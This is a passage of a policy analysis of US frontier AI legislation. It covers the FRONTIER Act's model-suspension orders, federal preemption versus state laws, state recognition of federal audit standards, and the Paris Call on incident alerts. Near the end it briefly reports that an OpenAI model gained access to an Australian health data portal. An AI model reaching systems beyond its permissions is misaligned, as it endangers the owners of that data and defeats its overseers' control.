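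The bill would also centralize the power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, but courts couldn't review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

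This process would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June directive against Anthropic, which gave no specific details of the security concern. Final orders would have to be published with reasons, though officials could redact them. An administration might still avoid the process by claiming to act on other grounds, such as ordinary export control.

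The FRONTIER Act is now H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It appears to be one of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, where Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the Act before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

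### One national rule or several state rules

The bill's sponsors argue that uniform standards would prevent rules from varying by state, which is a sensible aim because a developer normally releases the same model in every state. A national agency could also hire one strong technical team, while three states would compete for the same few engineers. The agency would have better access to classified information about foreign hackers, and it could act when an incident affected several states.

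For now, though, complying with the patchwork of state laws costs little. The three frontier laws are so similar that a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to all three states. If each extra filing took 50 staff hours at $200 an hour, the two additional reports would cost $20,000. Costs could become serious if 20 states adopted different definitions and audits. Congress has a better reason to prevent that divergence than to cancel the existing laws.

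Supporters of state action argue that Congress is slow and could lock in a weak rule. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Singer and colleagues argue in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy, and that the state needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

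The Hugging Face hack only partly supports this argument. It revealed a gap in California's reporting rule within a year of the law's passage. But Illinois had copied the same injury requirement, and its governor signed the Act on July 6, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the hack. The two states were therefore not testing different rules on this point. Illinois did add a new audit requirement, which California and New York can study before deciding whether to adopt it.

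A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would provide national coverage without ending these experiments. If Congress insists on preemption, it should preempt only the state duties that the federal law replaces, and the preemption should expire after three years, as it did in the June draft. Legislators would then have to review the evidence before renewing it.

### Recognizing equivalent rules

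States can also reduce duplication themselves. California's emergency services office may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Illinois has a broader version, in which a developer can declare that it will follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document. The state then treats the developer as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates the Illinois Act, so the state can still penalize it.

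The federal rule must require incident reporting and audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The voluntary testing framework under the June executive order wouldn't qualify. The FRONTIER Act might, but its yearly audit checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Illinois requires the federal audit to cover the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, so state officials would have to decide whether the framework audit covers enough. Unlike preemption, this approach leaves that judgement to the state and lets it withdraw recognition if the federal rule becomes weaker.

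Other countries could recognize each other's reports in the same way, but they have agreed on much less. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

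Shared alerts would be useful because a model can cause harm far from its developer, as when an OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health data portal in June. But a promise to share them will have little effect until the signers agree on which incidents to report and how quickly. They could start with a one-page form and a 72-hour deadline whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a computer system in another country.
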